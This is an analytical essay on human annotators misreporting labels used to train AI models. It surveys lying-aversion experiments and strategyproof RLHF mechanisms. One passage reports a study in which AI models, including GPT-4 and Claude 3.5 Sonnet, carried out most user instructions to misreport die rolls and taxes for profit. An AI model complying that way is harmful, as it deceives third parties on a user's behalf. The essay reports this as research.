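Brown and colleagues tested the manager's problem in a laboratory at Texas A&M University in April and May 2021, with 159 participants in 14 sessions. Two-thirds were workers. The rest were "staffers", who took the manager's place but made no decisions. In each round, the computer matched two workers with a staffer and made each worker a beginner or an expert with equal probability. Workers saw their own type but not their partner's. The staffer received $5 if the reports identified both workers correctly, $3 for one and $1 for neither.

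A beginner who claimed to be an expert therefore gained nothing, gave the other worker $2 and cost the staffer $2. Each session had three practice rounds and ten that counted. One of the ten, drawn at random, determined the participants' pay. Including a $10 fee for taking part, they earned an average of $13.61 for 40 minutes.

In the experiment, some workers typed a neutral label, "Option A" or "Option B". Others had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert", which made the same choice a true or false statement. Some workers in each group also had a third option, which read "I decline to state" for those typing statements about themselves. If only one worker in a pair declined, the mechanism treated that worker as the opposite of what the other had reported. A beginner whose partner declined would get $4 by being honest and $2 by claiming to be an expert, so lying was no longer a dominant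 strategy.

| Version | Beginners who reported truthfully | Beginners who took the third option | Change in how often the workers' preferred equilibrium occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral labels | 20% | – | Baseline |
| Typed statements | 65% | – | −39 points |
| Neutral labels, third option | 27% | 5% | −11 points (not significant) |
| Typed statements, third option | 51% | 9% | −38 points |

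With neutral labels and two options, both workers chose the action for "expert" 61 percent of the time, regardless of their actual skill. Sixteen of the 24 workers chose it in all ten rounds, compared with four of the 24 who had to type the statement. Staffers earned an average of $3.27 in the neutral version and 90 cents more in the explicit one, where each pair of workers earned about a dollar less in total. Experts reported truthfully at least 97 percent of the time in every version, so confusion about the payoffs is unlikely to explain much of the difference. The difference in beginners' honesty also holds up when each session counts as a single observation ($p = 0.001$).

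Ensuring that lying was no longer dominant helped much less. Brown and colleagues caution that this does not show that the workers were irrational. Lying was worse than honesty only when the partner took the third option, and so few partners did that lying cost a beginner an expected 5 cents a round with neutral labels and 9 cents with typed statements. Workers could gain far more by cooperating with each other. When workers had to type statements, the third option seems to have slightly hindered honesty, since fewer beginners told the truth and some declined to answer instead.

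Of the beginners who had to type a statement, 35 percent lied even though the lie gained them nothing. A theorist who assumed that everyone is partially honest would have predicted that none would. When the labels were neutral, four in five beginners chose the action that helped their partner at the staffer's expense, rather than choosing at random as indifferent people might. Perhaps they felt sympathy or hoped that other workers would do the same for them. Beginners therefore already had a reason to lie, and their dislike of lying had to outweigh it. It did so for about 56 percent of those who would otherwise have lied.

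Brown and colleagues attribute the change to lying aversion, which probably explains most of it. But the typed statements may also have clarified what the staffer's payoff depended on and how the workers were expected to behave. The cause matters little to a developer that only wants better labels.

### From the laboratory to labelling

The experiment suggests a simple change to an annotation interface. Annotators could submit the sentence "I read both answers and I think A is better" instead of clicking a button marked "A". This takes an honest annotator a few extra seconds and does not punish anyone for an unusual opinion. It also makes the meaning of a label less ambiguous, so a false label is more clearly a lie.

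However, the effect would probably be smaller than 45 percentage points. Beginners in the laboratory gave up no money of their own by being honest, and the $2 they could pass to a partner counted in only one round out of ten, whereas an annotator who skips the reading saves time on every task. A preference for honesty that outweighs doing a stranger a favour may not outweigh saving an hour's work.

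In the laboratory, the lie also had a visible victim, the staffer, who was a participant in the same session. The workers' screens showed what each combination of reports would cost the staffer. An annotator's false label makes a company's model very slightly less accurate and may eventually affect users whom the annotator will never meet. Developers could explain what the labels are for, but a description of future users is a weaker reminder of the harm than a person in the same room.

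Finally, the beginners knew they were beginners because their status was shown at the top of the screen. But an annotator who slightly prefers answer A, or who wants B to win for political reasons, can often persuade themselves that B is better and then submit the typed statement without feeling that they have lied. The statement should work best for plain facts about the annotator's own conduct, such as whether they opened both answers or used an AI tool.

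The closest match to the experiment is when annotators state their qualifications. Having a medical degree is a plain fact, as being a beginner was in the experiment. But developers often pay specialists more, so annotators can earn more by falsely claiming a degree, whereas beginners gained nothing by posing as experts. A developer would therefore be unwise to rely on an annotator's statement without also asking to see the degree.

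## How strongly people avoid lying

Unlike the beginners in Brown and colleagues' experiment, annotators who misreport usually gain something, if only time. To find out how people weigh such gains against honesty, researchers have to detect lies without making people feel watched, because people may be honest only because they expect to be checked.

### A die that only one person sees

In Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's *Lies in Disguise* (2008), students in Zurich rolled a die in private, with no experimenter in the room, and typed in the result of their first roll. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many Swiss francs, each worth about 80 US cents at the time, and a 6 earned nothing. The experimenters also invited the students to roll again as often as they liked to check that the die was fair, so the number left showing could not reveal whether a student had lied about the first roll.

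Nobody can tell whether a particular student lied. But a fair die lands on each number one time in six, so the reports of a large group reveal how much lying there was. These are the claims of the 389 students who took part in the basic version for the first time:

| Francs claimed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |
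| Share if all were honest | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

If nobody lies to earn less, the 6.4 percent who claimed nothing had all rolled a 6 and reported it honestly. People who are always honest roll a 6 one time in six, so they made up about 6 × 6.4 = 39 percent of the group. At most (35.0 − 16.7) × 6/5 = 22 percent always claim the maximum. We multiply by 6/5 because one in six of these people will have rolled a 5 and had no need to lie.

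More than a quarter of the students claimed 4 francs, far more than could have rolled a 4, so some of them must have lied but claimed one franc less than the maximum. The average claim was 3.52 francs. Honest students would have averaged 2.50 francs, and students who cared only about money would have claimed 5, so the group took about 41 percent of the extra money available from lying.

Honesty does not explain all of this restraint. In another version of the experiment, without a die, 34 students chose their own payment between 0 and 5 francs, and five of them took less than the maximum.

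### Ninety studies in 47 countries

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined data from 90 such studies, with 270,616 reports by 44,390 people. About half of the participants were students. The others included children, bankers, nuns and representative samples of the public.

To compare experiments that used dice, coins and coloured balls, Abeler and colleagues put every report on a common scale. A group scores 0 if it earns what honest people would earn on average, and 1 if everyone claims the maximum. The average score was 0.234, so people passed up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. With a top prize of $1, honest people would typically average 50 cents, and a score of 0.234 would mean that participants averaged about 62 cents.

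Larger prizes made little difference to the score. The most a person could gain ranged from a few cents to $50. An extra dollar lowered the score by 0.005 in comparisons between studies and raised it by 0.003 in comparisons within studies. Even on the within-study estimate, a $50 prize would raise the average score only to about 0.4.

This does not fit well with the idea that each person has a modest price for lying, like the invented annotator who would give up 30 cents a label to avoid it. If most people had such a price, they would be honest when the prize was small and lie when it was large. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi saw no clear change when they tripled the payments, and they suggest that the cost of a lie may rise with the gain. Most people may also be at the extremes, with some willing to lie for pennies and others unwilling to lie for $50. In that case an average lying cost describes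 hardly anyone, and a developer would learn more from the share of annotators who will lie at all.

Country of residence explained only a little of the variation. Abeler and colleagues also cite several studies in which people's claims in these tasks correlate with how much they cheat outside the laboratory.

### Being honest and being seen to be honest

Lying might carry a fixed cost, a cost that grows with the size of the lie, or a cost that comes from being thought a liar. Abeler and colleagues allow for all of these. In a simplified form of their model, a person whose true result is $t$ chooses the report $r$ that maximises

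$$m(r) - \theta_L\,c(t, r) - \theta_R\,\Lambda(r).$$

Here $m(r)$ is the value of the money, and $c(t, r)$ is the cost of the lie itself, which may depend on its size. $\Lambda(r)$ is the share of liars among people who report $r$. An observer who sees only the report would assign this same probability to its being a lie. The weights $\theta_L$ and $\theta_R$ differ from person to person.

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi argue that simple versions of the idea that people are more averse to larger lies cannot explain why more than one in six students claimed 4 francs. If everyone who lies adds the same amount to their roll, some who rolled low move up to 4, but those who rolled a 4 move up to 5, so claims of 4 never exceed one in six. They propose that people restrain their lies to disguise them. The disguise can work because many observers do not expect people to lie this way. When the researchers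 asked 41 newcomers to guess what others had reported, 25 thought that fewer than one in six had claimed 4 francs.

Abeler and colleagues show, however, that a fixed cost combined with one that rises ever faster with the size of the lie can also produce the pattern. Suppose each franc is worth 1 and a lie of $n$ francs costs $1.4 + n^2/6$. Someone due 4 francs would gain 1 by claiming 5, but the lie would cost 1.57, so they stay honest. Someone due 1 franc would gain 3 by claiming 4, and the lie would cost only 2.90, so they lie. Claims of 4 are then twice as common as they would be if everyone were honest.

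The pooled data ruled out some explanations. People who cared only about money would all have claimed the maximum. People who cared about money and about seeming honest, but not about being honest, would often have all given the same report, which never happened in these experiments. Eleven models still fitted the data, so Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people, who each drew one of two possible results, one paying more than the other.

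| What the experimenters changed | What happened | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of drawing the high-paying result, from 10 to 60 percent | The share of low draws reported as high rose by almost 30 points | A lying cost that depends only on the truth and the report |
| People's beliefs about how often others claimed the high result, by more than 20 points | No significant change | Wanting to behave or earn as others do |
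| Whether the experimenter could find out the true draw | Fewer false claims when the experimenter could | A lying cost alone, or conformity |

The odds of a high draw matter to someone who cares about seeming honest. Suppose 100 people draw, and a fifth of those with a low draw claim a high one. If only 10 draws are high, 18 of the 28 people who claim a high draw are lying, so an observer should think each of them 64 percent likely to be a liar. If 60 draws are high, 8 of the 68 are lying, or 12 percent. The same lie is much less suspicious in the second case, although it is just as large and just as false.

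Only two of the models Abeler and colleagues considered passed all the tests. In both, people want to be honest and to seem honest. A version with a fixed cost for any lie and a cost proportional to $\Lambda(r)$ reproduced the data from the 90 studies and the new experiments, and both costs were needed to do so.

*Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* tests the role of disguise more directly. Participants picked a number at random and were paid according to the number they reported. Most who lied reported the highest number. Smaller lies were more common when the experimenter could not see the true number and when the highest number was less likely to come up. A lying cost that depended only on the size of the lie would produce neither difference. The desire to disguise a lie explains both, because a smaller lie hides nothing from an experimenter who knows the true number, and reporting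 the highest number looks more suspicious when that number is rarer.

The evidence therefore favours a fixed cost of lying plus a cost of seeming dishonest. There may also be a cost that grows with the size of the lie, but there is little evidence that it is the main one.

### What this means for truthful mechanisms

A fixed cost of lying satisfies the triangle inequality, so a designer who can adjust payments loses nothing by asking for the truth. If people faced only this fixed cost, the arguments for tolerating exaggeration would matter little in practice.

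Those theorems do not cover the cost of seeming dishonest. They assume a fixed cost for each report and type, whereas $\Lambda(r)$ depends on what everybody else does. When the designer changes the payment for a report, different people make it, so the report becomes more or less suspicious and its cost changes.

This cost is also least useful to a designer when the mechanism works, because if everyone else is honest, $\Lambda(r)$ is zero for every report and a single liar arouses no suspicion. A truthful equilibrium therefore has to depend on the fixed cost and the payments, unless the designer can sometimes find out the truth. People made fewer false claims when the experimenter could see the draw, although there was no fine for lying. This suggests that even an occasional check may discourage lying by people who mind being found out.

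If lying carried only a fixed cost, everyone who lied on a rating scale would give the top rating. Concern for looking honest makes a slightly lower rating attractive, as it did for the students who claimed 4 francs. A developer that suspects only the sevens on a seven-point scale would therefore miss many inflated ratings.

### Oaths, practice and victims

Promising in advance to be honest can make people more reluctant to lie, depending on how the promise is worded. Zickfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States who were playing a tax game for money. Ten of the oaths significantly increased the share of tax people paid, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective one nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no significant effect.

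Shu and colleagues (2012) made the earlier and better-known claim that people are more honest if they sign a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. The original researchers and others failed to reproduce the result in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after evidence emerged that the data in one of its experiments were fabricated. A developer can easily add an oath to an annotation task, but should test the wording on its own annotators.

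The evidence on repetition is mixed. In Zurich, 111 students took part in the die experiment in at least two separate sessions. The share claiming 4 or 5 francs rose from 52 percent the first time to 77 percent the second, and the estimated share of honest people fell to 27 percent. These students may have become more confident that nobody could catch them, or learned that others lie. But Abeler and colleagues find that repeated reports, up to 50 per person, are associated with significantly less lying. The Zurich result compares separate visits, while the other covers people who report many times in a study, and neither covers people who label text for months.

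The die-roll studies suggest that a visible victim, like the staffer in Brown and colleagues' experiment, may matter less than one would expect. In one version of the Zurich experiment, any money a student did not claim went to another student. Students claimed slightly less in this version, but with about 80 in each group the difference was not significant. Abeler and colleagues found almost a dozen studies in which the money came from another participant, and people behaved much as they did when it came from the experimenter.

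Who hears a lie may matter more than who is harmed by it. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes work by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine as when they dealt with another person, and dishonest people preferred the machine. This fits the idea that people care how they look to an observer. It is discouraging for annotation, where most people submit their work through a web page and never speak to anyone at the company.

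Resentment also weakens honesty. In *Fairness and Cheating* (Houser, Vetter and Winter, 2012), participants first divided money between themselves and another person, then reported the result of a private coin toss. Those who felt they had received an unfair share were more likely to cheat on the toss, even though it had nothing to do with the person who had treated them badly. An annotator who thinks the pay is too low may feel similarly entitled to take shortcuts.

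### Handing the lie to a machine

People can also get a machine to lie for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this in 13 experiments. In the first, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned 1 to 6 cents for each, according to the number reported. One group reported the numbers themselves. The others each gave instructions to a simple program that reported for them, in one of three ways:

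| How the person instructed the program | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| No program: the person reported each roll | 95% |
| By stating which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| By choosing one of three sets of examples to train it on | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the program. About half used it, and among them the shares were almost the same.

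The people who used the dial could get false reports without stating one. Köbis and colleagues argue that this lowers the moral cost, because a person who sets a vague goal can avoid thinking that they lied. But even those who had to specify every false number were less honest than those who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected.

The figure of 15 percent probably overstates the effect, since Köbis and colleagues counted every setting short of full accuracy as cheating. Someone who chose the middle of the dial may have wanted a compromise without intending a particular false report. The main results still held when the researchers compared the numbers the programs reported. Without a program, 95 percent of participants were honest, far more than in Zurich. This may be because the stakes were at most 60 cents and the computer displayed the rolls, so participants could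 suspect that the experimenters knew the truth. Köbis and colleagues note that this version of the task tends to produce more honest reports.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI model. They reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for AI. Across this study's die task and a tax task in another study, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95 percent of these requests in the die task and 60 percent in the tax task.

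Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old, so the rates may not apply to current models. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting the die, added to the user's own instructions. General reminders about fairness and integrity were much less effective for three of the four models.

An annotator who asks an AI tool to "get through these quickly" is in a similar position to the people with the dial. The annotator never has to decide on a false label, and the tool has no conscience to stop it from producing one. If annotators had to report their AI use, they would face a plain question with a true answer, rather than only giving a vague instruction.

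### When fines and checks backfire

Fines and checks give people more reason not to report falsely, but they may also weaken the motives that made people honest without them. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which Gneezy and Rustichini had six of the ten Israeli day-care centres they studied introduce a small fine for parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

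The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare, which they could buy with a clear conscience. Deducting a few cents for each failed check could have the same effect on annotators, who might see careless labels as paid for. A small penalty would then lower the net cost of misreporting, because it would reduce lying aversion by more than it added to the expected penalty.

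Surveillance and control can also cause resentment. In an experiment reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006), one person chose how much to give another, who received twice that amount. Beforehand, the recipient could either set a minimum or leave the choice free. Most people gave less when the recipient set a minimum, and many said they took it as a sign of distrust.

In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated two versions of this experiment with 476 people. They again found that control reduced people's motivation, but unlike in the original study, the resulting loss was usually too small to cancel the benefit of the minimum.

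In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin and colleagues (2002) studied honesty rather than lateness or generosity, in a setting closer to annotation. They ran an experiment at a company whose employees raised money by telephone. The employees earned more when they reported more pledges, and could report pledges that nobody had made. The company varied how many of these false reports it appeared to detect. When it seemed to detect fewer, a significant fraction of employees cheated more, as standard theory predicts. Many others did not change their behavior, and employees' views of how well the company treated them helped explain the difference.

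These studies give a developer no good reason to abandon checks, but they suggest that a token fine is risky and that checks work better when annotators think the employer is fair. Because some people are honest without supervision, the main purpose of a check is to restrain the others, and a developer should design it so that it does not insult honest annotators or reduce their pay.

### Opinions that nobody can check

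Participants in die-roll studies know what they rolled, whereas an annotator's opinion of two similar answers may be weak and can shift while they decide what to report. The studies do not measure how much people mind misreporting an opinion, but their findings on the separate costs suggest that people mind it less than misreporting a roll.

The fixed cost applies only when people know they are lying, and an annotator who wants answer A to win may have half persuaded themselves that it is better. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi deliberately gave their students a similar excuse by letting them roll again, since reporting a number from a later roll may be easier than inventing one. Köbis and colleagues similarly found that honesty fell as it became easier for people to avoid stating the lie explicitly.

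A lie also attracts little suspicion when opinion is divided. Suppose 50 of 100 annotators honestly prefer A and 50 prefer B, but 5 of the second group report A. Only about 9 percent of the reports of A are then false, so an observer has little reason to suspect any one of them. If those 5 had instead falsely given a top rating that only 5 others gave honestly, half of the top ratings would be false. A biased annotator is therefore least likely to be suspected in close comparisons, where self-deception is also easiest.

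A developer can make annotators less comfortable telling such lies by asking them separately about things they plainly know, such as whether they found a factual error in a response. An annotator who wanted to misreport a preference would then more often have to state something they knew to be false, though the answers would not prove that the preference was sincere.

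## What an annotator can gain by misreporting

A false label can save an annotator time or earn them money, or it can move the trained model in a direction they like. The random clicker in the earlier example wanted only to save time. An annotator who wants influence may give up some pay to get it. How much influence they get depends on how the developer combines their labels with everyone else's.

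### Claiming to care more than you do

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study annotators whose only motive is to influence how the final model behaves. These annotators have no pay at stake and no lying costs. Each answer has measurable features, such as how direct or how cautious it is. Each of $k$ annotators has a private list of weights, $\theta_i$, for how much they like each feature, and an answer's value to them is the sum of its features, weighted by $\theta_i$. They label $n$ pairs of answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using either their true weights or false ones. The developer then trains a model to give answers with the highest average value.

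Suppose answer A scores ½ on both directness and caution, while answer B scores ¾ on directness and 0 on caution. One annotator values only directness and the other only caution, each with a weight of 1. A is worth ½ to each annotator, for a total of 1. B is worth ¾ to the first and nothing to the second, for a total of ¾, so the developer trains the model to give A. But if the annotator who likes directness pretends to dislike caution just as strongly, A seems worth nothing to that annotator. The reported totals are then ½ for A and ¾ for B, and the developer chooses B.

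A developer that tries to help the worst-off annotator, rather than maximise the total, can be misled by the same lie. Suppose the other annotator gives both features a weight of ½. The worst-off annotator then gets ½ from A and ⅜ from B, so the developer should choose A. If the annotator who likes directness again pretends to dislike caution, A seems worthless to them, so B appears better for the worst-off annotator.

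The most damaging lie the paper describes is about a feature that nobody values. For example, suppose ten annotators each give accuracy a weight of 1, and an eleventh values only humour. Answer A is accurate. Answer B is inaccurate and full of bullet points, but has a little humour, worth 0.01 to the eleventh annotator. This annotator labels as if bullet points had a weight of 10, the largest the method allows. B's reported total is then just above 10 and A's is just below it, so the developer chooses B. The eleventh annotator gains 0.01, and the others lose almost 10 in total. Collecting more labels does not help, because the developer has measured the false preference correctly.

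This example works only if the honest annotators' preferences are weak compared with the largest weight allowed. A limit of 2 would have stopped the eleventh annotator, but it would also have capped any honest preference above 2.

### One model fitted to everyone's labels

The lie about bullet points works because the developer estimates each annotator's weights separately and then adds them up. In ordinary training, the developer fits one reward model to all the labels together. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that fitting a single model limits each annotator's influence to their share of the labelling.

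They summarise a model's behaviour by its *impact*,

$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta) - \tfrac12\big)\big],$$

where $\alpha_z$ is the difference in features between the two answers in comparison $z$, and $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry formula. The impact measures how far the model's choices favour each feature, compared with choosing at random. If annotator $n$ provides a share $\lambda_n$ of the labels and labels as if their weights were $\hat\theta_n$, the fitted model's impact is

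$$\psi(\hat\theta) = \sum_n \lambda_n\,\psi(\hat\theta_n).$$

This follows because the best-fitting model favours each feature exactly as much, on average, as the labels do. The result assumes that the model is later used on the same kinds of comparisons the annotators saw, and that each annotator's share is the same for every kind.

When there is only one comparison, the model's chance of choosing A is the share of labels for A. In the example with eleven annotators, the ten who value accuracy choose A 73 percent of the time. An honest eleventh annotator would choose it about half the time, and the model would then choose A 71 percent of the time. If the eleventh annotator always chooses B, the model chooses A 66 percent of the time. The same lie led to a complete reversal when the developer added up separate estimates.

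An annotator can still gain by exaggerating. Suppose A is worth 1 more to an annotator than B. An honest annotator chooses A 73 percent of the time, one who doubles their stated preference 88 percent, and one who multiplies it by four 98 percent. In a pool of 100 annotators, one who goes from choosing A 73 percent of the time to always choosing it makes the model 0.27 percentage points more likely to choose A. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that anyone with a positive share of the labels gains by scaling up their true preferences, and that scaling them up further always gains a little more, so there is no best report.

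By their formula, the gain is small for people with strong preferences, who already choose consistently. With a single comparison, an annotator can gain at most $0.28\lambda_n$ by exaggerating, which happens when A is worth about 1.3 more than B. If A is worth 5 more, the most they can gain is $0.03\lambda_n$.

The incentive to misreport disappears if honest annotators always choose the answer they prefer, however slight the preference. Exaggerating then changes nothing, and choosing the other answer only moves the model away from what the annotator wants. On average, the fitted model behaves as if it picked an annotator at random for each question and followed that person's preference, so honesty is a dominant strategy. When labels are only nearly consistent, the difference from this ideal shrinks exponentially as consistency rises.

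Whether a real annotator can exaggerate therefore depends on why an honest one would sometimes choose B. If the annotator's opinion changes from day to day, exaggerating means lying by choosing A on days when B seems better. If they always think A is slightly better, they can honestly choose it every time. A developer can encourage this by telling annotators to choose the better answer however small the difference.

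The drawback is that the labels no longer show how much people care. Sixty people with a slight preference then outweigh forty with a strong one. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large in the worst case, but it was limited in the four sets of real choices they examined, one of which covered 2,387 people comparing language models' answers.

### Lying about a rival

The guarantee also depends on how the developer uses the fitted model. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the developer chooses between pairs of answers in proportion to the labels. A developer that instead trains a language model to produce the highest-scoring answer of all gives annotators another reason to lie. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that ordinary reward-model fitting implicitly ranks answers by the *Borda count*, a voting rule that people can manipulate. *Open Problems in Differentiable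 Social Choice* (2026) discusses this result and concludes that collecting labels is itself a problem of mechanism design.

When everyone compares every pair, an answer's Borda count is the number of comparisons it wins. Suppose three annotators rank the answers B, A, C and two rank them A, B, C. B wins eight comparisons, A wins seven and C wins none. If A's two supporters falsely say that C is better than B, B's total falls to six and A comes first. Both supporters reported every comparison involving A honestly, so a developer looking for bias towards A would have to check how they compared the other answers.

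### The price of ruling out manipulation

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method achieves in the worst case at most $1/k$ of the best possible average value, even with unlimited labels. They prove this by treating training as an election in which the candidates are possible model behaviours. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule that can choose among three or more candidates must always follow the same voter. If the rule can use chance, it must be a lottery over rules that each either follow one voter or choose only between two fixed candidates.

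Suppose each of ten annotators has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. They all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. This compromise is worth 9.9 in total, but following a single annotator, whether chosen in advance or at random, yields only about 1. Choosing between two answers fixed in advance will usually miss the compromise if there are many answers. A method that reliably found it would have to consider how much annotators like their second choice, and each annotator could then gain by pretending to dislike it.

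To get round this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently of the others. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works in four steps:

1. It estimates each annotator's weights separately, by maximum likelihood (the "MLE" in the name).
2. It puts a range around each estimate to allow for error.
3. For each feature, it takes the median of the annotators' weights, for every combination of values within the ranges.
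4. It chooses the model that does best if the true medians are the least favourable of these.

In the example with eleven annotators, the reported weights on bullet points are one 10 and ten zeros. Their median is zero, so the lie achieves nothing. If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, honesty would be a dominant strategy. Because it has to estimate them from $n$ labels per person, the most that annotator $i$ can gain by lying is, with high probability, proportional to

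$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\delta$ is the small probability that the bound fails. The number $\kappa_i$ is lower when the annotator's comparisons cover the model's possible behaviours better. Annotators cannot affect it, because it depends on which pairs they see and not on how they label them. Four times as many labels halve the bound. Annotators may still exaggerate preferences they really have, but this does no harm, since it only makes the direction of the preference easier to detect.

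The method may need many labels. Part of the bound on its overall error grows in proportion to $k/\sqrt{n}$, so doubling the number of annotators requires four times as many labels from each to keep that part the same. The rest of the bound shrinks as the pool grows only if the median weight approaches the average weight, which happens when preferences are symmetric but not in general. If 60 percent of people give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 40 percent give it a weight of −1, the median stays at 0.1 and the average at −0.34, however large the pool. The assumption that features are independent is also strong, since making an answer more thorough, for example, usually makes it longer.

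### Charging people for their influence

A developer that can charge people money can take into account how strongly they feel. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share the cost of training a model. Each group wants a model it likes and a low bill, and it reports its size and how much it values each possible response. The developer maximises the groups' total value minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

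Without payments, a group can nearly always gain by understating the value of responses it likes less. Sun and colleagues restore honest reporting with a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, which charges each group for the loss its report imposes on the others.

For example, suppose one group values response A at $1.00 and response B at $0.60, another group has the opposite values, and the original model gives each response half the time. With a standard penalty, honest reports leave the model unchanged, and each group gets $0.80 of value. If the first group claims that B is worth nothing, the model gives A 65 percent of the time, and the group's value rises to $0.86. But the group's payment also rises, from $0.02 to $0.12, so lying leaves it $0.04 worse off.

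The groups in Sun and colleagues' paper are customers, who expect to be charged, whereas annotators expect to be paid, so a developer would have to deduct the charge from their wages. The developer would also need each annotator to put a money value on the model's behavior, which someone who rates answers for a few hours may never have considered.

### Giving accurate annotators more weight

Another approach rewards annotators with influence instead of money. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, assume that annotators want their reports to carry as much weight as possible over many rounds. In each round, annotators state how likely it is that one response is better, and the developer takes a weighted average. It later learns from customers which response was really better, and multiplies each annotator's weight by

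$$1 - \alpha\,(\text{report} - \text{result})^2,$$

averaged over the round's comparisons, where the result is 1 or 0 and $\alpha$ sets how fast weights change. This is a proper scoring rule, so honesty gives the highest expected weight. Someone who thinks the chance is 60 percent expects a squared error of 0.24 if they say so, and 0.40 if they claim to be certain.

An annotator's incentive to misreport depends on the exact formula for the weights. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives an example in which the developer assigns a weight of 1 for an error of up to 0.2, 0.5 for a larger error of up to 0.5, and 0 for anything above that. An annotator who believes the probability is 60 percent then expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting 60 percent and 0.6 from reporting 80 percent. Hao and Duan also show that annotators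 can manipulate a common method that estimates reliability without knowing the right answers, because agreeing with the majority makes them look reliable.

In the 2026 paper, workers want either influence or pay, and the tasks have answers that the platform can verify later. For example, road sensors can show whether there was a traffic jam. Few such checks exist for whether an answer is kind or well written. The 2024 paper relies on customers' reactions, but these measure what customers like, which may not be what the developer asked annotators to judge.

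Kleine Buening and colleagues object that annotators care more about what the model does than about their weight in an average. An annotator with a political aim could answer honestly on neutral questions to build up weight, then use it on the questions that matter to them. This would reduce their weight somewhat afterwards, but in the last round they would have no future weight to lose.

### When influence is worth less than a lie costs

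None of these models includes a cost of lying. Adding one makes an approximate guarantee much more useful. If an annotator can gain at most 5 cents by misreporting and would give up 30 cents to avoid a lie, honesty is their best choice, even though the method is not quite strategyproof.

The averaging result shows how small the gain can be. One false label among $M$ labels on a topic moves the model's behaviour by $1/M$. Let $G$ be what it would be worth to the annotator to turn the model completely from the opposite view to their own, and let $c$ be the cost of telling one lie. Lying pays only if

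$$\frac{G}{M} > c, \quad\text{or}\quad G > cM.$$

If $N$ annotators each provide the same number of labels, each annotator's total influence is $1/N$. The table assumes 50 labels per annotator and reuses the invented figure of 30 cents for lying aversion.

| Annotators | Labels on the topic | Gain from one false label if $G$ is $1,000 | $G$ needed for lying to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | $2.00 | $150 |
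| 100 | 5,000 | $0.20 | $1,500 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | $0.02 | $15,000 |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | $0.002 | $150,000 |

If an annotator would pay $1,000 to change the model's view, an aversion to lying worth 30 cents is enough to prevent misreporting once there are more than 67 annotators. In a pool of 1,000, an aversion worth 2 cents would be enough. Neither would stop the same annotator from clicking at random to save a dollar's worth of reading, because that gain does not shrink as the pool grows.

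The calculation assumes that the model's behaviour shifts gradually. If the developer instead trains the model always to give the more popular answer, a label matters only when it breaks a tie. With 10,001 annotators who each label once and are equally likely to choose either answer, the chance that a given label breaks a tie is about 0.8 percent, or 80 times $1/N$. A false label is then worth $8 to someone with a $G$ of $1,000. If the expected split is 55 to 45, the chance is practically zero. Annotators therefore have the most to gain from misreporting on questions they know to be evenly divided.

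### Small topics and busy annotators

$M$ counts only the labels that bear on a topic. A developer with millions of labels may have just 100 on medical questions in Welsh, all from two people. Even if changing the model's answers to those questions were worth only $100 to one of them, each false label would be worth $1.00 to that person, more than three times the assumed lying cost.

An annotator's influence grows in proportion to their share of the labels, but so does the number of lies needed to use it. If every lie has the same cost, a larger share therefore doesn't change whether lying is worthwhile. But suppose the main cost is a single decision to be dishonest, which feels as bad as losing $15 however many lies follow. If $G$ is $1,000, an annotator with a thousandth of the labels gains $1 by always lying and stays honest, while one with a tenth gains $100 and lies. Scruples may therefore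 not restrain a developer's busiest annotators.

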